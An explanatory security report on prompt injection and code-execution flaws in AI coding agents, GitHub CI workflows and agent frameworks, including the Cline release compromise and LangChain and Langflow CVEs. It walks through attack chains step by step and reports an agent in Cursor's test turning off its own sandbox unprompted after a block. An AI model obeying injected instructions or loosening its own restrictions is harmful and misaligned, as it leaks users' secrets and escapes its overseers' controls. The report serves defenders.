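| Product | What a malicious page could do | Reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Put instructions in front of the agent and get a command run | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, with no advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address to the user and the agent | Fixed before Forever reported it | Fixed on 13 October in version 1.1.29 |
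| Codex | Read files elsewhere on the computer and send them out | 27 July | Not fixed; OpenAI said it was working on it |
| VS Code | Read files elsewhere on the computer and send them out | 10 September | Declined by Microsoft; not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read files elsewhere on the computer and send them out | 23 July | Declined by Anthropic, which accepted another company's matching report; unclear whether fixed |

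The file-reading attacks need one click. In Forever's scenario, a developer asks the assistant to set up a project that looks like a routine financial report. The assistant offers a link to a page inside it, and the developer clicks and sees nothing unusual. The page collected login keys and access tokens when the researchers tested it on their own machine. Until the vendors confirm a fix, it is safer to open local pages from unfamiliar projects in a regular browser, which restricts them far more.

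The Cursor attack was closer to IDEsaster. A web page showed a button labelled "Start setup" and passed a hidden command to the agent, which asked to run it. The user had to press Enter once. Cursor's sandbox then blocked the command, and the agent tried again with the sandbox off, although nothing on the page had told it to. In the test, the retry opened the calculator. Forever found that success depended on the model. As with Copilot's approval setting, the agent could remove a restriction meant to contain it.

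Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports, citing Workspace Trust. The argument has some force for VS Code, where a trusted project can already run programs, so an attacker gains little from a web page that only reads files. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are useless otherwise, and that the prompt therefore "provides zero protection to the user". That overstates the problem, since some people do refuse. But people who click on a page in a browser expect it to behave like a web page, and a prompt about trusting a folder doesn't prepare them for anything else. Anthropic accepted an equivalent report from Noma Security, filed a day after the one it declined, which suggests that its staff disagreed about where the boundary was.

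Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, as Cornelißen points out, so it benefits from alarming results. The two fixes and OpenAI's acknowledgement are still reasonable evidence that the flaws were real.

### Whether every old feature needs a new review

Marzouk argues that vendors left the editor out of their threat models because its features had been there for years and seemed safe. The proposed remedy, "Secure for AI", is to re-examine existing features whenever a company adds an agent that can use them. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted by ReversingLabs, links this to CISA's earlier position that AI is no exception to Secure by Design, the agency's programme for getting vendors to build security in from the start. Krell would have vendors ask what an autonomous agent could do with each feature of the base editor.

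Research on browsers supports the idea. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several browsers with built-in agents, including some that leaked data from one website to another. The attacks resembled older ones that web developers had spent years building defences against. Adding an agent brought them back because it could act across sites that the browser normally keeps apart.

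Editor features can be dangerous even without an agent. Datadog Security Labs notes that in the Contagious Interview campaign, attackers used the editor's task file to run malicious scripts as soon as a victim trusted the folder.

The agent changes who can use these features. An attacker used to need a file of their own in a project that the victim opened. Now a Slack message can be enough, if an agent reads it while working in the victim's own project. Workspace Trust helps little there, because the developer has correctly marked the project as trusted before the harmful setting arrives. A feature that passed review because "only trusted people can edit this file" needs another review once an agent can write to that file.

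A complete review is harder than Marzouk's principle suggests. Editors add features every month, and thousands of extensions bring their own settings. Cursor and Roo Code had both just dealt with the settings file but had missed the workspace file. The problem also extends beyond the editor. Many web developers keep a local server running that reloads the project whenever a source file changes. An agent can then run code just by saving an ordinary source file, which no list of sensitive configuration files would include.

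## What changes when an assistant runs in an automated workflow?

A developer who runs a coding agent on their own machine has chosen the project and can refuse a prompt or close the terminal. Many teams also run coding agents in CI workflows, the automated jobs that build and test a project on a server, where the agent runs unattended.

On GitHub, a workflow is a text file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them, such as a new pull request or a new issue (a bug report or request). Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may receive the project's files, the text of the issue, cloud credentials, keys for publishing packages and a GitHub token, which lets the job act on the repository. Vendors offer ready-made components, called actions, that start an agent inside a job. Maintainers use them to label and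 answer issues, review pull requests, and read the results of failed builds and propose fixes.

Anyone with a free GitHub account can open an issue on most public projects, so strangers can supply the agent's input. Nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so the workflow's author has to decide in advance what the agent may do. If the job holds keys that publish software, a successful attack can reach everyone who installs the project.

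### An invented workflow and its dangerous combination

The workflow below answers new issues. The action and its option names are invented, but real workflows have the same parts.

```yaml
name: Answer new issues

on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]        # TRIGGER: a new issue starts the job

permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write            # SECRET: the GitHub token can edit issues

jobs:
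  triage:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: example/agent-action@v1
        env:
          # SECRET: can release the package
          PUBLISH_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.PUBLISH_TOKEN }}
        with:
          # SECRET: pays for the model
          api_key: ${{ secrets.MODEL_API_KEY }}
          # TRIGGER: accepts issues from anyone
          allowed_users: "*"
          # TOOLS: what the agent can do
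          tools: "read_files, shell, comment"
          # UNTRUSTED TEXT: the title and body below
          prompt: |
            Label this issue and reply to its author.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
```

GitHub replaces the last two expressions with whatever the stranger typed, and the model receives it together with the maintainer's request as one prompt. Suppose the stranger adds a paragraph to a plausible bug report, claiming that every reply must include a diagnostic list of the job's settings. If the model complies, it uses the shell to list the environment variables and the comment tool to post them on a public page. The stranger can then copy the publishing token and release a malicious version of the package.

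Microsoft recommends a test that it calls the Agents Rule of Two. A workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The invented workflow combines all three. Some obvious repairs leave part of the problem in place:

| Change to the file | What a stranger might still achieve |
|---|---|
| Remove the publishing token | Steal the model key and a token that can edit every issue |
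| Remove the shell | Read secrets with the file tool and post them in a comment |
| Remove the comment tool | Send secrets out over the network with the shell |
| Accept only maintainers' issues | Nothing through a new issue |
| Remove all tools and the publishing token, and have a separate script apply one of five labels | Get the wrong label applied |

Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the file-tool route against Claude Code in a laboratory. Linux presents a program's environment variables, including any secrets stored in them, as a file. Claude Code's shell ran in a sandbox without the secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox and could open the file. The researchers injected text instructing Claude Code to provide the API key without its recognisable first characters. This got past both the model's safeguards against revealing a key and GitHub's automatic redaction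 of secrets. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128 on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft's report.

### PromptPwnd

Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning tools, described this combination in December 2025. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* names four affected integrations: Gemini CLI, Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex action and GitHub AI Inference, which sends prompts from a workflow to a model. Workflows inserted issue titles, pull request descriptions or commit messages directly into the prompt, then gave the model tools and a powerful token.

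The best-documented case is Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted incoming issues. The workflow first stored the issue's text in environment variables, a standard precaution against a stranger's text running as a shell command. This doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the model still reads the text. The agent could use only four commands, three of them for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but those were enough to leak credentials. Aikido's test issue contained a passage disguised as additional project instructions, and the model replaced the issue's text with the API key and GitHub token. Aikido ran the test in a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days.

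Claude Code Action and the Codex action were safer by default because only people with write access to the repository could start them, but each had an option to let anyone do so. Codex was vulnerable only if a second unsafe setting was also enabled. With Claude Code Action, the option alone was almost always enough for Aikido to extract a privileged GitHub token, even when Claude fetched the issue itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. GitHub AI Inference became risky when a workflow connected it to GitHub's MCP server.

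Aikido also reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies were exposed, but it does not name them, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable. Google's fix is stronger evidence that the pattern existed in important projects.

### Pull requests that bring their own settings

An attacker can also use a pull request to compromise a workflow without manipulating the model's behavior. In the CI variant of TrustFall, Utevsky put a malicious MCP server definition in a branch that Claude Code Action checked out. On a developer's machine, the server would not have started until the developer accepted the trust prompt. The action runs Claude Code without a terminal, so no prompt appears, and it approved all of a project's MCP servers automatically. In Utevsky's own test repository, the server started within seconds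 and sent the runner's environment variables, including a secret planted for the test, to an outside address.

Utevsky described this as a current weakness in May 2026, but Anthropic had already released a fix for the official action. The security company Tenable had reported the same flaw on 12 February. According to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an automated reviewer first dismissed the report as a configuration issue, but Anthropic reopened it the same day and confirmed a fix on 24 March. OSV's *Claude Code Action* (2026) says that before Claude Code starts, the action now restores the project's Claude Code settings and MCP definitions from the base branch, the version that maintainers have already accepted. OSV lists 1.0.74 as the first fixed version and Tenable lists 1.0.78, so 1.0.78 is the safer minimum.

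The fix is in the action, so it does not protect a team that starts Claude Code from its own script. Utevsky advises against running Claude Code from a script on unreviewed pull requests. Utevsky also recommends pinning the action to one exact version, which keeps a compromised update out of the workflow but also leaves any old flaw in place until somebody changes the pin.

Gemini CLI had a similar weakness. When it ran without a terminal, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded environment variables from it, so a malicious pull request could run code. In auto-approve mode, it also ignored detailed limits on commands, so a workflow meant to allow only a harmless text-printing command allowed every command. Google had recommended such limits for workflows that read strangers' issues. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) rates the combined problem 10 out of 10 for severity. Since version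 0.39.1, released in April 2026, Gemini CLI enforces the limits and requires the workflow's author to declare trust in the folder. The author does this once, in the workflow file, and the declaration covers every pull request that the job opens.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude answered new issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that anyone on GitHub could start the workflow and that Claude could run shell commands in it.

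Otherwise, the workflow looked fairly restricted. Its GitHub token could read the code but not change it, and the only other secret in the job was the key for the model. The keys for publishing Cline were in a separate nightly release job. The two jobs were connected through GitHub's cache, which stores downloaded packages so that later jobs can start faster. The triage and release workflows used the same name for their cached packages (Willison, 2026).

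Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, set out how an attacker could get from one job to the other:

1. The attacker puts instructions in an issue's title, and the agent installs a package containing the attacker's code.
2. That code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, and GitHub deletes the legitimate entries to make room.
3. The code stores altered packages under the names the release job expects.
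4. The release job loads them that night, and the attacker's code runs beside the publishing keys.

GitHub had made this easier the month before. It used to remove excess cache entries once every 24 hours, but from 20 November 2025 it removed them immediately, so an attacker could complete the attack in a single run. The keys for nightly test releases could also publish the version that ordinary users installed, because the two editor marketplaces tied keys to a publisher and npm, the JavaScript package registry, tied them to a package.

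Khan tested only the first step, on a copy of the repository and with a personal API key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code in every attempt. Khan later said, in an update quoted by the AI Incident Database (2026), that there had been no overt testing on Cline's own repository. Someone else was active on that repository, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reconstructs some of that activity from public GitHub records. The other entries in this table come from Khan and Cline.

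| Date | Khan and Cline | Unknown outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately; several later messages bring no fix | |
| 31 January to 3 February | | An account named "glthub-actions" opens and closes test issues; release jobs fail in a way that suggests cache tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and begins replacing its keys | |
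| 10 February | Khan forwards the outsider's message to Cline | Somebody tells Khan anonymously that they hold working keys |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced every key | |
| 17 February | Cline publishes a clean version about eight hours after the bad one | Somebody publishes cline 2.3.0 with a stolen npm key |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. Its staff had checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the page did not list this one.

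The unauthorised release differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added installation command that installed the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Cline found no other unauthorised release and no change to its editor extensions, which most of its users use. grith, quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), put the number of downloads at about 4,000. Downloads can include automated installations and repeats, so fewer people were probably affected.

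Cline describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that posed no security risk. That is a little generous, since users who hadn't asked for it got an agent that could run commands, but Endor Labs also judged the overall impact low in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. The attacker could have used the same key to deliver software that stole passwords.

Somebody certainly stole a publishing key and used it, but how they got it is less certain. grith presents the issue title as the entry point, while Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious path and says the starting point is unclear. The test issues and failed release jobs fit Khan's route well, and nobody has published a competing explanation.

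### Attacks that pass from one job to another

Cline's triage job was dangerous because it shared something with another job. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, found a similar connection in workflows that Anthropic had published as examples. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a triage workflow that was open to everyone and had a token that could edit issues. A second workflow answered maintainers who mentioned Claude, and it could obtain a token with write access to the code. An attacker could steal the weaker token through the triage workflow, wait for a maintainer to call Claude in an issue, and edit that issue before Claude read it. Claude would then treat the attacker's text as if a maintainer had written it.

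RyotaK also found that Claude Code Action treated every automated account as trusted. Anyone can create such an account and use it to open issues on other people's public projects. Anthropic's repository for the action had a workflow with this weakness, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it. Anthropic fixed this flaw within four days of the report in January 2026, but the remaining fixes continued through several rounds until version 1.0.94.

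Google's Agent Development Kit, an agent framework, had a public-facing agent that could only read, label and comment on pull requests. Pillar Security noticed that the agent's comments came from an account with collaborator rights. If a stranger's pull request could make the agent post a comment addressed to Gemini CLI, that comment would start a second agent with far greater privileges. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) reports that Google deleted the vulnerable workflows after the demonstration.

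In April 2026 another team, led by Aonan Guan, hijacked Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. In August, Novee presented flaws in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that those repositories ran the products' default configurations. Novee's Elad Meged chose these vendors so that nobody could blame the results on ignorance of how agents work, according to Arent's *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*.

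These were all demonstrations by researchers, but Microsoft has also seen outsiders try prompt injection in public repositories. In one case, an issue disguised as a feature request led an agent to add a hidden script to a documentation page and propose the change as a pull request. If a maintainer had merged it, the script would have stolen the session tokens that keep visitors logged in. The repository was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

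### What the vendors changed

The official integrations are considerably safer than they were when Cline set up its workflow.

| Product | Change in 2026 | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Refuses automated accounts by default | Strangers posing as trusted bots |
| Claude Code Action | Takes project settings from the base branch | Pull requests that start their own MCP servers |
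| Claude Code Action | Ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger | Altering a maintainer's request |
| Claude Code Action | No longer publishes a summary of each run by default | Leaks through a public page |
| Claude Code | File tool refuses sensitive system files | Reading secrets outside the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | Requires declared trust and enforces command limits | Automatic loading of hostile settings; unlisted commands |

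None of these changes helps a workflow whose author deliberately admits all users and gives the agent a shell. The Hacker News (2026) advises such authors to supply no secrets beyond the model key and the GitHub token, and to remove any tool that could send data out. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, recommends against admitting all users. This advice seems right for any agent that can run commands, because it is hard to recognise every tool that can send data out. For example, GitHub's command for displaying an issue accepted any web address, so an injected instruction could put a secret in it. Anthropic had to write a wrapper that accepts only issue numbers.

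### Safeguards that hold when the model fails

Microsoft suggests telling the agent in its system prompt that issues and comments are data from untrusted authors. This helps, and so does a newer model, as Nakibly and Babo's replays of real attacks suggest. But a stranger can try repeatedly at almost no cost. If an injection works once in 100 attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

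1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Filing a hundred strange issues would attract attention, but an attacker can test most attempts on a private copy. Automatic redaction of secrets and lists of permitted commands also reduce the chance of a successful attack but don't eliminate it, since researchers have bypassed both.

Other safeguards remove something the attack needs:

- **Trusted triggers** keep strangers from starting the agent. They work only if the agent also reads nothing that strangers wrote. In Tenable's case, a maintainer's comment could start the agent on an outsider's pull request.
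- **Read-only tokens** prevent the agent, or a thief, from using the token to change code or issues. They do not protect other secrets in the job, and Cline's read-only access to its code did not protect the cache.
- **Separate jobs** keep the model away from powerful keys. In the invented workflow, an agent without tools could suggest a label, and an ordinary script in a second job could check the suggestion against a fixed list before applying it. The second job must not load a cache or run files that the first could have altered.
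- **Isolated releases** keep the publishing keys out of reach. Cline removed caching from its release jobs and replaced its permanent npm key with short-lived credentials tied to a particular workflow. Both changes matter, because malicious code inside a release job could publish during that run even without a permanent key.

According to Endor Labs, Cline had set up a safer publishing process before the attack, but the old key still worked and let the attacker bypass it.

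Separating jobs is harder when the agent repairs builds, because its output is code, which a script can't check against a short list of allowed outputs. The agent can still work without the keys used for publishing and submit its repair as a pull request. A maintainer then has to read the change before any job that holds keys, including automatic tests, runs it.

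## What flaws do agent frameworks themselves contain?

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are finished products. A company that wants its own agent, for instance to answer customers' questions or search contracts, usually builds it with an agent framework and related tools. Any flaw in the framework can then become a flaw in the application, whose users rarely know which framework it relies on.

Four causes recur in the published advisories. Some software runs code supplied by a model or a stranger, and some rebuilds saved objects from data an attacker can influence. Development servers accept requests from anyone who can reach them, and connection software trusts whatever a remote server sends. The table gives one well-documented case of each.

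| Flaw | Cause | What the attacker needed | Score out of 10 | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Runs submitted code | Network access to the server | 9.8 | Before 1.3.0 |
| LangChain core, CVE-2025-68664 | Rebuilds objects from untrusted data | A way to get structured data into the application, directly or through the model | 9.3 | Before 0.3.81; 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 |
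| MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-49596 | Server without authentication | A developer who visits a malicious website while the tool is running | 9.4 | Before 0.14.1 |
| mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514 | Trusts a remote server's data | A developer who connects to a malicious MCP server | 9.6 | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 |

All four scores are in the critical range. The Inspector's score uses a newer version of the scale, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

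### Running code that a model wrote

Many applications have a model write a short program and then run it immediately. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems by running code the model writes from a user's description. An attacker with access only to the text box can phrase the "problem" so that the model writes code that encrypts the site's database or returns its contents.

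The first systematic study of this weakness was *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, which T. Liu, Deng and colleagues circulated in 2023 and presented at a security conference in 2024. RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running arbitrary code over a network. The team built LLMSmith, which *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes as a static analysis tool, one that examines source code without running it. Such a tool can trace the calls from a function that application developers use to one that executes code, and so find places where a prompt could lead to code execution.

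*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that researchers found 13 flaws in six frameworks. Twelve allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read or write arbitrary files. The researchers also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. A third is a high proportion, but these were 51 particular applications from the frameworks' early days, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is now.

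Later studies have collected flaws from public records. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembled 116 flaws and separated those with a model in the loop from those in the surrounding software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories on GitHub. Code injection was the most frequent category, with 24 occurrences, and command injection and the unsafe loading of saved objects had 22 each. The study found no type of programming error specific to language models.

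That result fits the cases in the table, which involve errors web developers have known about for decades. A model's answer is another route by which untrusted text can reach the flawed code. But advisories record only what somebody looked for and reported, so these counts may understate problems that lack an established category.

### From a model's answer to a restored object in LangChain

LangChain is one of the most widely used agent frameworks. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, cites about 98 million downloads in a month, though many of them were probably automated. The flaw was in `langchain-core`, the package that the rest of LangChain depends on.

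Programs often save an object from memory as text (serialisation) and rebuild it later (deserialisation). LangChain marks the objects it saves with a reserved key, `lc`. When it loads a dictionary (a set of named values) that contains this key, it builds the object the dictionary describes.

Ordinary data can contain the same key. The functions that save objects, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, should have escaped such data, which means wrapping it so that LangChain would later recognise it as plain data. They did not, and the loading functions could no longer tell an attacker's dictionary from a real LangChain object. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces LangChain's advisory, calls the model's response fields the most common route for an attack. It works as follows:

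1. The attacker places instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. They lead the model to produce a reply in which an extra field, such as `additional_kwargs` or `response_metadata`, contains a dictionary with the reserved key.
2. The application streams the agent's progress. LangChain saves the reply as text, including the attacker's dictionary, without escaping it.
3. LangChain loads the text again, finds the key and treats the dictionary as a description of one of its own objects.
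4. If the dictionary describes a secret, LangChain replaces it with the value of an environment variable that the attacker named, such as an API key. If it describes an object of an approved class, LangChain creates that object with the attacker's settings.

The attacker still has to retrieve the stolen value. If the application puts the restored data back into the conversation, the attacker may be able to read it there. Cyata also found a method that works even if the attacker never sees a reply. One approved class, which connects to Amazon's Bedrock model service, sends a web request as soon as LangChain creates an instance of it. An attacker could choose the address and have the request carry an environment variable.

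Cyata looked for a way to run arbitrary code but did not quite find one. An attacker could restore a prompt template in Jinja2, a format that can run Python code, but the code would run only if the application later filled in the template. The severity score reflects this, with a high rating for the loss of confidential data and a low one for the attacker's power to change things.

Neither the advisory nor Cyata says how often the first step, the prompt injection, would work. The success rate probably depends on the model and on how the provider fills the extra fields. Some applications also accept structured data directly from users, so an attacker targeting them doesn't need the model.

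The error had been in LangChain for two and a half years. Cyata suggests that people overlooked it because it was a missing line of code, which is harder to notice than a faulty one. Auditors also tend to examine the functions that load data, while this error was in the functions that save it. LangChain's developers acknowledged the report within a day and published the advisory on 24 December 2025, 20 days after they received the report.

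Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 escape the reserved key, stop filling in secrets from environment variables by default, restrict which classes LangChain will rebuild, and block Jinja2 templates unless the developer allows them. Cyata counts 12 affected uses of LangChain, including event streaming, message history and some caches, and advises developers to upgrade instead of working out whether their code reaches one of them. LangChain's JavaScript version had a parallel flaw, CVE-2025-68665. According to GitLab, attackers could use it to steal secrets only if the `secretsFromEnv` option was on.

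### What LangChain had to fix again in May 2026

The stricter defaults did not apply to every part of LangChain. Some older functions still set the loader to accept any class on the full list, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-44843 with a score of 8.2. LangChain fixed it in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3, along with a way to bypass the new escaping. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) credits the same researcher, among others, with reporting the bypass.

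The most plausible harm was to the agent's memory. An attacker could send a dictionary that LangChain would restore as a chat message and store in the conversation history. The attacker could label the message as coming from the system or the model. Later replies would then draw on a history the attacker had partly written.

LangChain responded by deprecating three older interfaces, including the one for message history, instead of trying to make them safe. Applications that converted user input to plain text before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be vulnerable, since the attack works only if the input keeps its nested structure.

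### A code check that ran the code

Langflow is a web application in which people build agents by connecting components on a screen. Each component is Python code that the user can edit. Langflow had an endpoint (an address on the server that accepts requests) for validating this code, and before version 1.3.0 the endpoint did not require a login. According to Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, researchers at the security company Horizon3 noticed the endpoint within a few minutes of opening the source code.

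The endpoint executed only the function definitions in the submitted code. Defining a function in Python does not normally run the instructions inside it, but Python does evaluate two things at that point: the default values for the function's inputs and any decorators, which are expressions that modify the function. An attacker could put any code in either place, and the server ran it while checking the function.

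In this attack, the attacker sent Python code straight to the server, without using a model or prompt injection. The attacker could then read the server's environment variables, which included the administrator's password in Horizon3's test.

Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, by requiring a login for the endpoint. The CVE was published on 7 April, and somebody published a working exploit two days later. At that point, Sunkavally found more than 500 Langflow servers open to the internet. On 5 May, CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

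Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes a campaign in which attackers collected the addresses of public Langflow servers, then used a published exploit to look around each machine and read its secrets. They also installed Flodrix, malware that makes a computer help flood other sites with traffic. In the cases Trend Micro investigated, the malware contacted its control server and then deleted itself, because the attackers had started it with an invalid argument. Trend Micro thinks they were surveying the servers to choose later targets. The security writer Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, reports that ransomware groups have used the flaw too.

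### The same endpoint in 2026

The 2025 fix restricted who could reach the endpoint, but the endpoint still ran submitted code. Langflow's automatic login gave any caller an administrator's access token without a password, so an attacker could request a token and then use the endpoint as before. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 2 July says that this worked on default installations with automatic login enabled. By 21 August, attackers were exploiting the flaw, according to Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026).

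Version 1.10.1 removed the underlying error. Resecurity explains that Langflow now compiles the submitted code without executing it, which is all a syntax check requires. Automatic login remained, and another route to code execution soon followed. The next table lists flaws IBM disclosed in the second half of 2026.

| Flaw | Route to running code | Account needed | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
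| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login, then the validation endpoint | No | 9.8 | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-8481 | The validation endpoint alone | Yes | 9.9 | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-93680 with CVE-2026-110186 | Automatic login, then Langflow's own MCP tools | No | 9.8 each | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-110193 | The built-in assistant writes a component that contains system commands | Yes | 8.8 | 1.13.0 |

Trent explains that IBM's earlier changes to automatic login shortened the token's life, but Langflow still gave tokens to anonymous callers. Another IBM *Security Bulletin* describes a similar incomplete fix, in which a default setting for MCP connections could make Langflow treat anonymous callers as the administrator. Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, turned automatic login off by default. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, notes that IBM offers no workaround for older versions. As of early November,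 Trent knew of no confirmed attacks using the October flaws.

In CVE-2026-110193, a model generates the dangerous code, as in the cases LLMSmith looked for. Langflow scanned the assistant's code for forbidden patterns, but its list missed some. Lists of forbidden environment variables in coding agents are incomplete in the same way.

*Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 1 September that attackers have also used a separate Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which lets them run Python without an account. Attackers are therefore known to have exploited at least three Langflow flaws, which makes Langflow a much clearer case of real harm than LangChain. Langflow is also easier to attack because anyone can scan the internet for its servers and attack them all in the same way.

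### A debugging tool that websites could reach

The MCP Inspector is Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. Tenable counted more than 38,000 downloads of it a week in 2025. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes its two parts, a web page and a proxy. The developer uses the web page, and the proxy passes requests from the page to the MCP server under test. The proxy can start programs on the developer's machine, because testing a local MCP server means starting it.

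The proxy did not check that requests came from the Inspector's own page. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), anyone who could send the proxy a request could make it launch a command. Its developers may have thought this was safe because the proxy ran on the user's computer, where outsiders could not normally connect to it.

A web browser on the same computer, however, runs code from every site the developer visits. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25442 · Unknown · Mcp Inspector* (2025) describes an attack that combines a known browser weakness with cross-site request forgery, in which a site makes the visitor's browser send a request to a different service. The weakness is called 0.0.0.0 Day, after the network address through which a public website could reach programs on the visitor's machine. A developer who opened a malicious page while the Inspector was running could lose control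 of the machine without clicking anything on the page. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, warns that an attacker could then steal data, install a backdoor and move on to other computers on the network.

Version 0.14.1 requires authentication and accepts connections only from the local machine, according to Tenable's statement in SME Channels' *Tenable Research Red Flags Critical AI Tool Vulnerability That Requires Immediate Attention*. Authentication matters more because the request in this attack comes from the local machine.

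The same error appeared in another product within a year. OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* (2026) describes MCPJam Inspector, a separate tool for developing MCP servers. In version 1.4.2 and earlier, a single web request could make it run an attacker's code, without the developer having to visit a website. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, higher than that of the earlier Inspector flaw.

### A login address that ran a command

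mcp-remote connects an agent to MCP servers on other machines. Many such servers require the user to log in through OAuth, a standard method in which the user enters a password on a web page. mcp-remote asks the server for the address of that page and opens it in the user's browser.

A malicious server could reply with an address that contained a command. JFrog explains that the command ran when mcp-remote tried to open the address. The developer saw what looked like an ordinary connection attempt. The severity record in OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) lists user interaction as a requirement because the developer had to set up the connection first.

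People who add a remote MCP server accept some risk, since it can send false results or prompt injections to their agent, but they have no reason to expect that it can run programs on their computer. In that respect a remote server should be safer than the local servers a project can declare, but the flaw let remote servers run programs too.

JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) links to a code fix for the flaw and lists no other protection for the affected versions. The general remedy is to treat the address as untrusted, accept only ordinary web addresses, and never pass one to a command interpreter.

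### Who is responsible for a dangerous component

Framework developers often say that a component is dangerous by design and that applications must use it carefully. In its documentation of the May 2026 flaw, for example, LangChain tells developers never to pass user-controlled data to `load()` or `loads()`. An application that passes web requests to the loader anyway is at fault.

But in CVE-2025-68664, LangChain's own streaming functions passed the data to the loader, so developers could be vulnerable even if they had followed every warning about `load()` or had never heard of it. A warning protects only developers who know they are calling the dangerous function. When a framework calls it for them, the framework's developers have to make sure the data is safe.

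Langflow's case is less clear, and the official view of it has changed. In 2025, Sunkavally considered several older Langflow CVEs "questionable" because they required the attacker to have an account or the operator to have turned authentication off. Langflow lets every logged-in user edit and run Python on the server without a sandbox, which Sunkavally called "remote code execution as a feature". By this reasoning, a logged-in user's ability to run code is intended behavior rather than a flaw.

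Yet in July 2026, the ability of any logged-in user to run code through the validation endpoint received its own CVE, described in Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026). It scored 9.9, higher than the flaws that need no account, because the scorers judged that the damage could spread beyond Langflow itself. The newer view is more convincing because Langflow distinguishes ordinary users from administrators, so operators who create an ordinary account for a colleague will assume that it has limits. Sunkavally found the distinction hard to understand when both could take over the server.

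The same argument continues over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP Server Security* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that an audit linked a weakness in MCP software to 14 serious CVEs across a dozen platforms, and that the protocol's creator called the behaviour expected. When a dozen teams misuse the same component, its design is probably part of the cause, even though people who know the protocol may well expect the behaviour.

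Framework developers have the most influence through the defaults they set. By default, LangChain filled in secrets from the environment, Langflow logged strangers in automatically, and the Inspector's proxy required no authentication. An application developer can change a default only after learning that it exists. Switching to safer defaults can also cause problems. LangChain's new ones break some existing applications, and Trent warns that Langflow operators who upgrade without first preparing accounts for password login can lock themselves out. These are reasons to announce a change well ahead and explain how to prepare for it, but Langflow kept automatic login on for more than a year after attackers began targeting its servers.

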